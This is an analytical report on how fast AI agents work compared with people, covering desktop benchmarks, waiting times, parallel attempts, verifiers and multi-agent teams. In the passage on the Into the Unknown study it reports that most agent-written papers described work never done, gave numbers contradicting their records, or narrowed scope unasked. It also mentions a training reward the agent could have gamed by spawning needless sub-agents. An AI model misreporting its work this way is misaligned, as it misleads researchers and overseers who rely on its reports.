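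The agents of 2024 are far out of date. METR's time-horizon tests include RE-Bench, with a pass mark based on what people achieved in about eight hours. METR now warns that the full set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest agents of 2026 can probably reach the RE-Bench pass mark in most attempts. Passing doesn't show how long they take, or whether people would still overtake them with more time.

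Programming contests suggest that agents have also become better at using long periods of time. OpenAI lost AtCoder's ten-hour optimisation final to a person in 2025 but won the two-day final a year later.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko included ten problems from past AtCoder contests of this kind and asked agents to work on them for between ten minutes and about four hours. Astra's average performance score against the original human contestants was 3,067, compared with 2,518 for Sol and 2,398 for Fable. AtCoder gives its highest colour band to ratings of 2,800 and above, so Astra performed like a top human contestant. But the problems are public, and solutions may have been in the training data. The averages also combine short and long runs, so they don't show how quickly Astra reached that level.

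### The measurements side by side

The table lists the times from these studies. For the 222 benchmark tasks, the scores are averages over 16 of the 18 benchmarks and come from separate runs in which the agents were asked to work for a specified time. They therefore only roughly indicate how well the agents did when no working time was requested.

| Task | Human time | AI time | Speed ratio | Success rate | Date |
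|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that agents completed (METR) | mostly measured | not published | "several" | successes only | 2026 |
| 16 office and engineering tasks, both succeeded (Wang and colleagues) | measured | 11.7% of the human time | 8.5 | agents 47%, people 85% over all tasks | 2025 |
| 220 professional assignments, GPT-5 alone (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 min, self-reported | 4.5 min | 90 | 39% better than the expert's work | 2025 |
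| The same, with an expert reviewing and redoing the work | 404 min, self-reported | about 360 min, including the expert's time | 1.12 | expert redoes the other 61% | 2025 |
| 222 benchmark tasks, Fable 5.1 (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) | not measured | 13 min (median) | unknown | average score 55% | Oct 2026 |
| The same, GPT-6 Astra | not measured | 10 min (median) | unknown | average score 62% | Oct 2026 |
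| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol | not measured | 6 min (median) | unknown | average score 56% | Oct 2026 |
| Rebuilding a program, Claude Opus 5 | not measured | 93 min (median) | unknown | score 97% | 2026 |
| Seven research problems (RE-Bench), best agents | 8 hours | 8 hours | slightly below 1 at the people's score | people narrowly ahead | 2024 |

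## On what work are agents as slow as people, or slower?

Agents lose much of their speed advantage on work that takes many small steps, makes them wait for something they can't speed up, or leads them to repeat steps without making progress. Ordinary desktop work used to be the clearest example. In 2025 an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs in a document. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) estimated that the same job would take someone with basic computer skills under 30 seconds, which gives a speed ratio of at most about 0.04.

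### One screenshot and one decision at a time

An agent that works through the screen usually sees it only as separate screenshots. It takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, the model chooses an action, and the harness clicks or types. Then the agent takes another screenshot and repeats the process.

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents of 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a set of 369 short desktop tasks. S2 spent 53% of its time planning its next action and 34% reflecting on its last one. GTA1, which requested several plans at once and used another model call to choose between them, spent 75% of its time planning and 23% judging the plans. Screenshots and actions together took about 3% of S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. On a task to create a user account with restricted access, S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes, or roughly 48 seconds per step.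 GTA1 took almost twice as long.

Steps also became slower as a run went on, and a late step could take three times as long as an early one. At each step, both agents sent the model the history of the whole run. If the model reads n screenshots at step n, it reads 55 in a 10-step run and 1,275 in a 50-step run, about 23 times as many. A provider can avoid much of this rereading by storing the model's calculations for the part of the prompt it has already read.

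The paper's headline result is that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but this isn't a direct count of steps. Abhyankar and colleagues calculated an efficiency score:

> (human steps ÷ agent steps, averaged over all tasks, with failures counted as 0) × (1 − average steps in failed runs ÷ step limit)

The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks and had an efficiency score of 15.6%, a ratio of about 2.7. The figure of 4.3 comes from a stricter count of human steps, which treats all the actions a person could take from one screenshot as a single step. Long failed runs also lower the efficiency score, which makes the successful runs look more wasteful than they were. If failed runs used half the step limit on average, a ratio of 2.7 would mean that the agent took only about 1.3 times as many steps as necessary on the tasks it completed. The human steps are also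 the shortest routes that two graduate students could find, and most users would probably take a few more steps.

### Desktop work in 2026

The fastest agents now do short desktop tasks about as quickly as people. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on 50 OSWorld tasks, all on the same virtual machine setup. The published human time for OSWorld is 112 seconds. Eight combinations had a shorter average time, and 34 took more than twice as long. The comparison is rough because the human time is a median over the full set of tasks, while the agents' times are averages that include failed runs.

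*OSWorld 2.0* contains much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 96 minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 52 of these tasks. The table shows some of their results, with speed ratios based on human times of 112 seconds and 96 minutes. The scores give partial credit for unfinished work.

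| Model and reasoning setting | Short tasks: time | Score | Speed ratio | Long tasks: time | Score | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90 s | 91% | 1.3 | 15 min | 68% | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 127 s | 92% | 0.9 | 21 min | 77% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 86 s | 88% | 1.3 | 23 min | 52% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 250 s | 92% | 0.4 | 34 min | 60% | 2.8 |
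| Kimi K3 (max) | 444 s | 90% | 0.3 | 80 min | 29% | 1.2 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Astra on the short tasks but took four to five times as long as Astra did on its low setting. A person would have finished these tasks faster than Kimi.

The speed ratios are higher on the long tasks, which take people about 48 times as long as the short ones. Astra on its low setting needed only about seven times as many rounds of looking and acting, with an average of 43 on the long tasks and 6 on the short ones. As in the study by Wang and colleagues, agents can replace much of the clicking with code. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code and file operations.

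The ratios for long tasks are probably too favourable to the agents, though, because the agents left so much of the work unfinished. When *OSWorld 2.0* came out in June, the best agent had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Suppose Astra takes 21 minutes per task and fully completes half of them, and a person does the other half from the beginning, taking 96 minutes each. The average time is then 21 + 0.5 × 96 = 69 minutes, and the speed ratio falls from 4.7 to 1.4.

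Agents save a lot of time when they do more in each round. Astra on its highest setting took 127 seconds per short task when it could request several actions at once, and 183 seconds when it could request only one. Its score was the same either way. On a spreadsheet task that involved tidying a column of film titles, Astra took 97 seconds in a run where it entered formulas for successive rows, and 40 seconds in a run where it filled the whole column with a single formula.

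An agent can also lose time by reasoning too little. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote an average of 1,598 tokens per short task on its low setting and 4,125 on medium. On low, however, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, and the agent called the model 56 times per task, compared with 33 on medium. It took an average of 492 seconds per task on low and 268 on medium, and it also scored much higher on medium. But Gemini 3.8 Flash took twice as long on medium as on low without scoring any higher on the short tasks.

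On some tasks, being slow makes an agent fail. One hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0* has a pop-up that keeps moving around the screen. People close it easily, but the agent finds the close button in a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks.

### Waiting for everything else

An agent often has to wait for programs, tests or experiments that take the same time however fast it thinks. Even after a click, it has to wait a moment for the program to respond. The *OSWorld 2.0* tests included a 3-second pause after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when it took them one at a time, so the pauses added about 16 minutes to the average task.

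Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of a job and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The job then takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time, so it is faster by a factor of

> 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If thinking is 40% of a job and becomes 20 times as fast, the result is

> 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/20) = 1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6

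If thinking became 20 times as fast, a ten-hour job that included six hours of compiling code, running tests or waiting for other results would take 6.2 hours. Even if thinking took no time, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast. For a 20-fold speedup in thinking to make a whole job ten times as fast, thinking must account for about 95% of the job's original time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the worker needs the same number of tests or experiments as before. An agent that makes more mistakes than a person may need more of them, and can then be slower overall. Suppose a person thinks for h hours and runs an experiment n times, waiting w hours for each result. An agent thinks s times as fast but needs m runs. The agent takes longer than the person when

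> (m − n) × w > h × (1 − 1/s)

If a task takes a person 3 hours of thinking and an agent thinks 20 times as fast, the agent saves 2.85 hours. It could use that time to run about 170 extra one-minute tests and still finish no later than the person. If the task instead requires a day-long training run, the person takes 27 hours and the agent just over 24, a speed ratio of 1.1. If the agent needs a second run and the person doesn't, the agent takes just over 48 hours and the ratio falls to 0.56. The same applies to laboratory work, where a culture may need days to grow. It is unclear how many extra runs current agents typically need on work like this.

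Removing a wait doesn't always save time either. Aggarwal and colleagues found that test systems usually take 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause. They built a version that does this in 2 to 28 milliseconds. For Astra on its low setting, this cut the test system's share of the time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. If nothing else had changed, the average time per task would have fallen from 90 seconds to 77. Instead it rose to 99, with nearly the same score.

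This happened because screenshots now arrived before the program had responded. In one case Astra opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. Astra averaged 8.2 rounds per task instead of 5.9. A model could learn to wait a tenth of a second before requesting a screenshot, but the models tested had not learned to use such a fast system well.

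### Runs that go in circles

Some runs take a long time because the agent is stuck. When Abhyankar and colleagues asked GTA1 to make Bing a browser's default search engine, it used all 100 of its permitted steps, 72 of them in loops, and failed. In the worst loop, one part of the system correctly called for a click on the list of search engines, but another part kept placing it near the browser tabs. This loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. In GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, loops of this kind accounted for about two-thirds of the steps.

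These agents are out of date, but the 2026 models in *OSWorld 2.0* still devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from and fixing mistakes. A person usually tries something else after clicking the same spot three times without effect.

Longer runs don't reliably produce better work on scientific tasks. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 image-analysis tasks from published biological studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through a time-lapse recording. Each agent made three attempts and had up to four hours per task, or two in most of the sessions that tested different models in the same harness. Scores varied more between attempts by the same agent than between agents. The time an attempt took didn't show whether it was right, so a biologist without the correct answer couldn't use run time to choose between conflicting results.

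*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer runs. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each tried to do the research and write a paper for each of the 15 follow-ups. They had no time limit, and when an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times to check and improve its work. The 135 papers took 1,943 hours in total, an average of 14.4 hours each.

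None of the papers met all the conditions. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge, which found that 114 of the papers failed the check for honest reporting, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents had also reduced the scope of the research without being asked to, which presumably shortened some runs.

If a scientist needs a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, for such a paper, an agent that takes 14.4 hours looks about 12 times as fast. But none of the 135 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below about 2.2%. At that rate, an agent would need an average of at least 45 attempts to produce one acceptable paper, or about 650 hours if it made them one after another. It would then take about four times as long as the scientist. This is only a rough illustration, because the month is an assumption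 and the 135 attempts cover nine agents and 15 different problems. The 14.4 hours also include the time the agents' experiments took to run, and some problems required a machine with eight powerful Nvidia chips.

Neither study shows that extra time is useless. Hard tasks tend to take longer and fail more often, so long runs can have worse results even if every extra minute helps. Suppose that 90% of five-minute runs and 95% of ten-minute runs succeed on an easy task, while 10% of 20-minute runs and 20% of 40-minute runs succeed on a hard one. More time improves the results on both tasks, but when all the runs are pooled, the longer ones mostly fail. Failure can also make a run longer, because an agent that is stuck may keep working while one that succeeds early can stop.

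The results of *Into the Unknown* also can't show whether a longer run makes full success more likely, because no paper met all the conditions. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to vary it themselves and keep the task the same. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this by asking agents to work for longer, and scores rose on about a quarter of tasks.

### What faster chips would change

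Faster chips would speed up desktop tasks a great deal, because agents still spend most of their time on these tasks waiting for the model. Astra on its low setting took 89.5 seconds per short task, of which only 13.8 were spent carrying out actions, returning screenshots and waiting through pauses it had requested. If the model's part, the other 75.7 seconds, ran 20 times as fast, the task would take 17.6 seconds. People take 112 seconds, so Astra would go from 1.3 times as fast as a person to 6.4 times as fast.

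This is optimistic, because the 75.7 seconds include more than the model's calculations. Astra wrote an average of 1,579 tokens per task, which would take about 24 seconds at the 67 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured in November. That speed was for a different setting, so the split is approximate. Some of the remaining 52 seconds went on reading screenshots, which faster chips would also shorten. The rest went on network requests, the harness's own work, and possibly queues at the provider. If only the writing became 20 times as fast, the task would still take about 53 seconds.

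Faster chips would also let an agent click sooner after each screenshot, so it might catch the moving pop-up. They would not shorten the two-second pauses in the test systems, the time a website takes to load, or the days a culture needs to grow. Training runs on the faster chips would also finish sooner if researchers kept the runs the same size.

Faster steps would not help an agent finish a task if it is stuck repeating a mistake. If every step were 20 times as fast, GTA1's 27-minute loop would last less than a minute and a half, but GTA1 would still use up its 100 steps without changing the search engine.

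## Can more computing power shorten the wait?

Extra chips can shorten the wait in two ways. In parallel sampling, a model makes several full attempts at a problem at once, and a vote or a verifier picks the answer. Each attempt takes as long as before, but the user doesn't have to wait through failed attempts one after another. The other method splits a single solution into parts and works on them at the same time, which makes the solution itself faster to produce if the parts don't depend on each other.

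### Several complete attempts at once

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attempt takes 40 minutes and succeeds 30% of the time. Running attempts one after another until one succeeds takes 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average, or 133 minutes. Running nine at once gives a 1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 96% chance of a correct result after 40 minutes, but uses the computing power of nine attempts instead of an average of 3.3.

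If all nine fail, the user can start nine more. The table gives the average time and computing power for batches of different sizes.

| Attempts at once | Chance of success in the first 40 minutes | Average time to success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 133 min | 3.3 |
| 2 | 51% | 78 min | 3.9 |
| 3 | 66% | 61 min | 4.6 |
| 5 | 83% | 48 min | 6.0 |
| 9 | 96% | 42 min | 9.4 |
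| 20 | 99.9% | 40 min | 20.0 |

Running two attempts at once instead of one cuts the average wait by about 40%. It uses only 18% more computing power, because the second attempt often replaces one that the user would have made later. Going from nine simultaneous attempts to 20 more than doubles the computing power but saves less than two minutes.

The wait can't fall below the length of one attempt, so parallel sampling can speed up a task by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That maximum is 3.3 in this example and 1.1 if the model succeeds 90% of the time. At a success rate of 5% the factor could reach 20, but the user would need to run 45 attempts at once for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Parallel sampling therefore helps most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where the speed ratio tends to be lowest. The AI in the example is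 less than half as fast as a person who needs an hour if it retries in sequence, and 1.4 times as fast if it runs nine attempts at once.

A person or a program still has to choose among the attempts. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common answer. It needs no verifier, but it only works for answers that are easy to compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Best-of-n uses a verifier to score the attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. The 96% above assumes a perfect verifier.

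Voting, which picks the most common answer from several attempts, can do worse than a single attempt when most attempts are wrong. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the correct answer wins a vote among nine attempts only 10% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, three correct attempts may be enough to win. With a 60% success rate, voting among nine raises accuracy to at least 73%.

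### When attempts fail together

The formula overstates the benefit when tasks differ in difficulty. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that it has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but nine attempts solve 99.8% of the first half and 61% of the second, or 81% overall instead of 96%. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest, nine attempts solve 30%, the same as one.

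Real models are somewhere in between. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, so no number of attempts would raise its success rate on those tasks much above two-thirds.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which repeated attempts added little. The study used small models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and made the attempts differ by randomly switching off parts of the model. One model solved 23.3% of a set of school mathematics problems in a single ordinary run. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 25.7% of the problems, and 16 attempts did no better. If every problem had the same 23.3% chance of being solved and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would solve 88%. Another model rose from 44.5% to 64.9% with 16 attempts,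 so the benefit depends a lot on how much the attempts differ.

### Imperfect verifiers and slow attempts

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also 10% of the wrong ones. With a success rate of 30%, correct attempts make up

> 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%

of those it accepts. Nine attempts then give a correct final answer about 80% of the time, and extra attempts can't raise this above 81%.

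Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how many correct answers are lost when the wrong attempt is chosen. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 cases. In 457 of them, at least one of the three programs was correct. When the models read their own three programs and picked one, they submitted a correct program in 376 cases, fewer than the 419 they got right by answering once. The most common reason for missing a correct program was that the model returned no usable choice. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests printed with the problem raised the number of correct submissions to 453.

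Mathematics problems don't come with example tests. One model had a correct answer among its three attempts on 38 of 60 problems, but it picked a correct answer on only 30. It solved 31 when it answered just once.

If a person checks the attempts, the checking can take longer than the attempts save. A first review took 109 minutes in GDPval. At that rate, reviewing nine versions would take over 16 hours, while an expert could do the whole assignment in under seven hours.

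Attempts also vary in length. With a reliable verifier, the user can run several at once and stop them all as soon as one produces a correct result. GPT-6 Astra's six successful attempts at Erdős problem 74 lasted between 5 and 19 hours, and a proof checker can confirm each one. Running all six at once would have produced a proof after 5 hours. With a plain majority vote, the user may have to wait for the slowest attempt, and wrong attempts often take longer.

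### Dropping weak attempts early

A vote can stop before every attempt has finished. If five of nine attempts agree, the other four can't change the result. Other methods stop attempts early if they look unpromising.

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind called STEP. As a model writes its chain of thought, it calculates a large set of internal numbers for each token. At every paragraph break, a very small network uses those numbers to estimate the chance that the chain will end in a correct answer. The researchers trained this network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect chains from older contest problems. STEP averages the estimates for each chain and deletes the chain with the lowest average when the chip's memory is full. At the end, it chooses an answer by a vote across the remaining chains, giving more weight to those that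 scored higher.

When many long chains share a chip, the numbers stored for their earlier tokens fill the chip's memory, and the software running the model pauses some chains until others finish. In one test with 64 chains, waiting took 1,526 seconds and writing took 1,256. STEP eliminated the waiting and cut the writing to 1,024 seconds.

The table shows accuracy and average time per problem on a single Nvidia chip. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests for school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

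| Model and test | One chain | 64 chains with a vote | 64 chains with STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 77.5%, 204 s | 83.3%, 2,259 s | 85.0%, 891 s |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 55.2%, 282 s | 62.9%, 2,891 s | 66.3%, 1,061 s |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.3%, 81 s | 67.1%, 484 s | 68.2%, 378 s |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, HMMT 2024 and 2025 | 55.2%, 270 s | 65.9%, 2,467 s | 67.1%, 637 s |

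Liang and colleagues emphasise that STEP takes 45% to 70% less time on average than an ordinary vote. For a user who wants an answer quickly, the comparison with a single chain is more relevant. STEP took 2.4 to 5.2 times as long as a single chain across the tests, though the extra time improved accuracy.

This is mostly because all 64 chains shared one chip. On AIME, the DeepSeek model wrote about 129 tokens a second with a single chain and about 750 a second in total with 64. The chip's output rose nearly sixfold, but it had 64 times as much to write, so the vote took 11 times as long. With a separate chip for each chain, the wait would depend on the longest chain. The test allowed each chain up to 64,000 tokens. At 129 tokens a second, a chain of that length would take over eight minutes, more than twice the average time for one chain.

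STEP also works on fewer kinds of task than best-of-n because it ends with a vote, which requires answers in a fixed form. Liang and colleagues note that it would need another way to combine attempts for programs or long texts.

### Dividing one solution into threads

Some steps in a chain of thought don't depend on each other. A model might check three separate cases of a proof, or solve an equation by one method and confirm the result by another. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to find such steps and do them at the same time.

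The model begins by writing as usual. When the work can be divided, it writes a numbered outline of independent subtasks. A small program called an orchestrator then sends the model one request per subtask, and the model works on them in parallel threads, none of which has access to the others' text. After the slowest thread finishes, the orchestrator joins all the text, and the model continues from there. It can divide the work again later, but a thread can't split into further threads. This runs on ordinary software for serving language models.

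Training took three stages. GPT-5 first went through 53,000 of Qwen3-8B's own solutions, looked for parts that could run in parallel, and rewrote them in the new format. Only 959 of the results were good enough to use. After training on these, the model produced parallel solutions of its own, and the researchers trained it on 17,491 that were correct and properly formatted. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried problems and received a reward for each correct answer of

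> 1 + the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5 × (1 − critical path ÷ total tokens)

A wrong answer earned nothing. A correct solution with 20,000 tokens and a critical path of 15,000 would earn a bonus of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The researchers kept the bonus small so that the model wouldn't give up accuracy for speed.

Rewarding a model for working in parallel can lengthen its critical path and make it less accurate. Under a standard method of scaling rewards, the bonus for parallel work had too much influence whenever all of the model's attempts at a problem were correct. On AIME 2024, the model trained this way wrote 30,100 tokens per problem, compared with 21,100 for the final version. More of its text was in parallel threads, but its critical path was 18,700 tokens rather than 16,900, and its accuracy was five percentage points lower.

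Across six sets of mathematics problems, ThreadWeaver nearly matched the accuracy of an ordinary version of the same model, 71.9% against 72.2%, and reduced the average critical path from 15,100 to 13,200 tokens, a speedup of 1.14. Averaging the speedups of individual problems gives 1.22, because short problems, which sped up more, then count as much as long ones. The speedup ranged from 1.03 on AIME 2025 to 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations. The largest speedup on a single problem was 3.56.

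These figures are based on token counts. In a timed test, 50 problems took an average of 162 seconds each on one chip and 142 seconds with the threads spread over four, again a speedup of 1.14. ThreadWeaver's critical path was shorter by a factor of 1.23 on the set these problems came from, so starting and joining the threads used up some of the gain.

Multiverse and Parallel-R1 are earlier attempts to run reasoning in parallel. The table uses the figures that Lian and colleagues collected for AIME 2024. Dividing the total number of tokens by the number on the critical path shows how much of the work ran in parallel.

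| Method | Model size | Accuracy | Total tokens ÷ critical path | Solutions that used threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse | 32 billion | 52% to 54% | 1.04 to 1.18 | not given |
| Parallel-R1 | 4 billion | 16% to 19% | not given | 14% to 63% |
| ThreadWeaver | 8 billion | 80% | 1.25 | 85% |

The accuracies depend mainly on the models each group started from, so they are little help in judging which method of dividing the work is best. Parallel-R1's model, for instance, writes much shorter chains of thought. The parallelism figures are more informative. They are all low, and they still slightly overstate the speedup. ThreadWeaver's 1.25 compares its critical path with its own total length, which was about 9% longer than an ordinary solution. Compared with the ordinary solution, the speedup on AIME 2024 was 1.14.

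### Teams of agents

Larger jobs may be easier to divide than a single proof. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model that can split a task and assign the parts to copies of itself. According to Kimi's announcement, a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents can make up to 1,500 tool calls and work up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Willison, in *Kimi K2.5*, takes this claim to mean that Moonshot trained the model to split up tasks and handle long sequences of tool calls.

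The 4.5-fold speedup is Moonshot's best case, and it is a modest gain for a swarm of up to 100 workers. If the swarm used all 100, Amdahl's law implies that the part of the job that couldn't be divided took about a fifth of the original time. Moonshot says in Kimi's introduction to the swarm that it works best on tasks that can be done in parallel, such as broad research.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward that Moonshot used in training. The reward had three parts, based on the result of the task, real speedup over working in sequence, and whether sub-agents finished their work. Moonshot gradually reduced the last two parts to zero during training. These parts encouraged the model to try working in parallel early on, but if they had stayed, the model could have collected reward by starting needless sub-agents.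 Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training.

Independent tests suggest that dividing the work well matters more than running many agents. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of parallel work, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Agents waste time when they wait for each other or repeat each other's work.

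The best-documented example is a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a chip. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch at Anthropic, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of chips.

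No agent directed the others. Each agent chose a task and claimed it by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Agents often made conflicting changes to the same code, but they could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no faster than one agent. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault lay in that selection, and different agents could look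 for different bugs. Some bugs still required another method because they appeared only when two particular files were compiled together.

A person had to notice this problem and design a workaround, which depended on a finished compiler that did the same job. Most software projects have nothing comparable to check against.

Each agent wrote 8.75 million tokens on average, which would take about 30 hours at an assumed 80 tokens a second. Two weeks have 336 hours, so if the agents ran continuously, they spent most of their time on something other than writing, such as reading, running tests and compiling. Carlini found that Claude would spend hours on tests, so he added an option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. One agent writing all 140 million tokens at the same speed would have needed 20 days for the writing alone, so the team of agents saved time, although nobody ran a single agent for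 comparison.

There is no human time for the project either. A programmer who worked 80 hours in those two weeks would have had to write 1,250 lines an hour to keep up, which nobody can do for long. But the agents' compiler is unfinished. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked, and Carlini couldn't fix several of the defects. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, who called the compiler a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build.

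### Problems where each step needs the last

Some problems have few parts that can be worked on at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, more parallel computing isn't enough, and progress requires more steps in sequence. In an easy Sudoku puzzle, for example, several people could share the work because many blanks can be filled in independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard one, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

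The formal distinction between parallel and serial problems comes from the theory of computation. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a manageable number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of that logarithm, and inherently serial otherwise.

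One example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off and produces each new row by a fixed rule that looks at each cell and its two neighbours. There is probably no general way to find row 1,000 much faster than working through the rows before it. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist among those that computers can solve in a reasonable time, though most theorists believe they do.

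The theory is also about the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most examples that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. They also say that their hypothesis applies less to problems where the number of possibilities explodes, because the main obstacle is then the total amount of computing. Searching for a proof can be one of these problems. Each idea may take a long chain of reasoning, but a hundred copies of a model can try a hundred ideas at once.

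So the hypothesis doesn't predict which real tasks extra chips will fail to speed up. The kernel looked like one indivisible task to 16 agents until Carlini found a way to divide it. But ThreadWeaver's speedup of 1.03 on AIME 2025 suggests that current models can divide little of the work in some hard mathematics. When steps depend on each other, only making each step faster helps, so Liu and colleagues recommend investing in chips with shorter delays, such as those from Cerebras, as well as in more chips.

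### Can parallel attempts replace a longer chain or a stronger model?

Several short chains can beat one long chain if the long one is wordy. In the Nvidia study *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model to be brief by giving no reward to answers over a length limit. Its answers became more than 70% shorter without losing accuracy. Generating several of these short answers in parallel gave about 27% higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than the original model achieved in the same wall-clock time. But the model had been retrained as well as run in parallel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running in parallel. The result is good evidence that the original model's long chains contained a lot of unnecessary text, but weaker evidence about chains in which every step is needed.

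Yang and colleagues compared parallel attempts with revision, in which the model criticises its first answer and then rewrites it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems in one attempt, 48 with revision, and 52 when it wrote three answers and chose one. The study recorded costs but not times. If every stage takes equally long, revision takes three stages (answering, criticising and rewriting), while parallel attempts take two (writing three answers at once, then choosing). Parallel attempts were therefore probably faster and more accurate here, but they cost nearly twice as much, and a difference of four problems could be chance.

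Neither approach brought Flash up to the level of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 57 of the same problems in one attempt. The gap was much larger on tasks that involved operating apps, where Opus completed 148 of 160 and Flash at most 82. On programming contests, Flash had no gap to close because it solved 99 of 100 problems in a single attempt.

The agent tasks in this study add another obstacle, because an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting a file, so it can't make four attempts and keep the best. Yang and colleagues had the models write several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. On average this didn't help, and on the app tasks it lowered the success rate by more than four percentage points. Two of the five models often failed to produce usable plans or choices, so the result is a poor test of choosing among plans. Agents that work on a copy of a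 system, as they can with most programming, could still make several complete attempts.

Small models can do surprisingly well if they get enough attempts and a perfect verifier picks out the right answer. Roberts and colleagues gave each model the same computing power per question, so a model with a tenth of the weights would get ten times as many attempts. Small models trained on unusually large amounts of text did better than larger ones trained in the standard way. But all the models had fewer than a billion weights and answered simple questions, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, whether or not anyone could have identified the right one.

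For repeated attempts to help, a weaker model must also have some chance of solving the task. Four of the five cheap models that Yang and colleagues tested solved none of 30 difficult command-line tasks in a single attempt, while Opus solved 13.

### What the speed costs when chips are scarce

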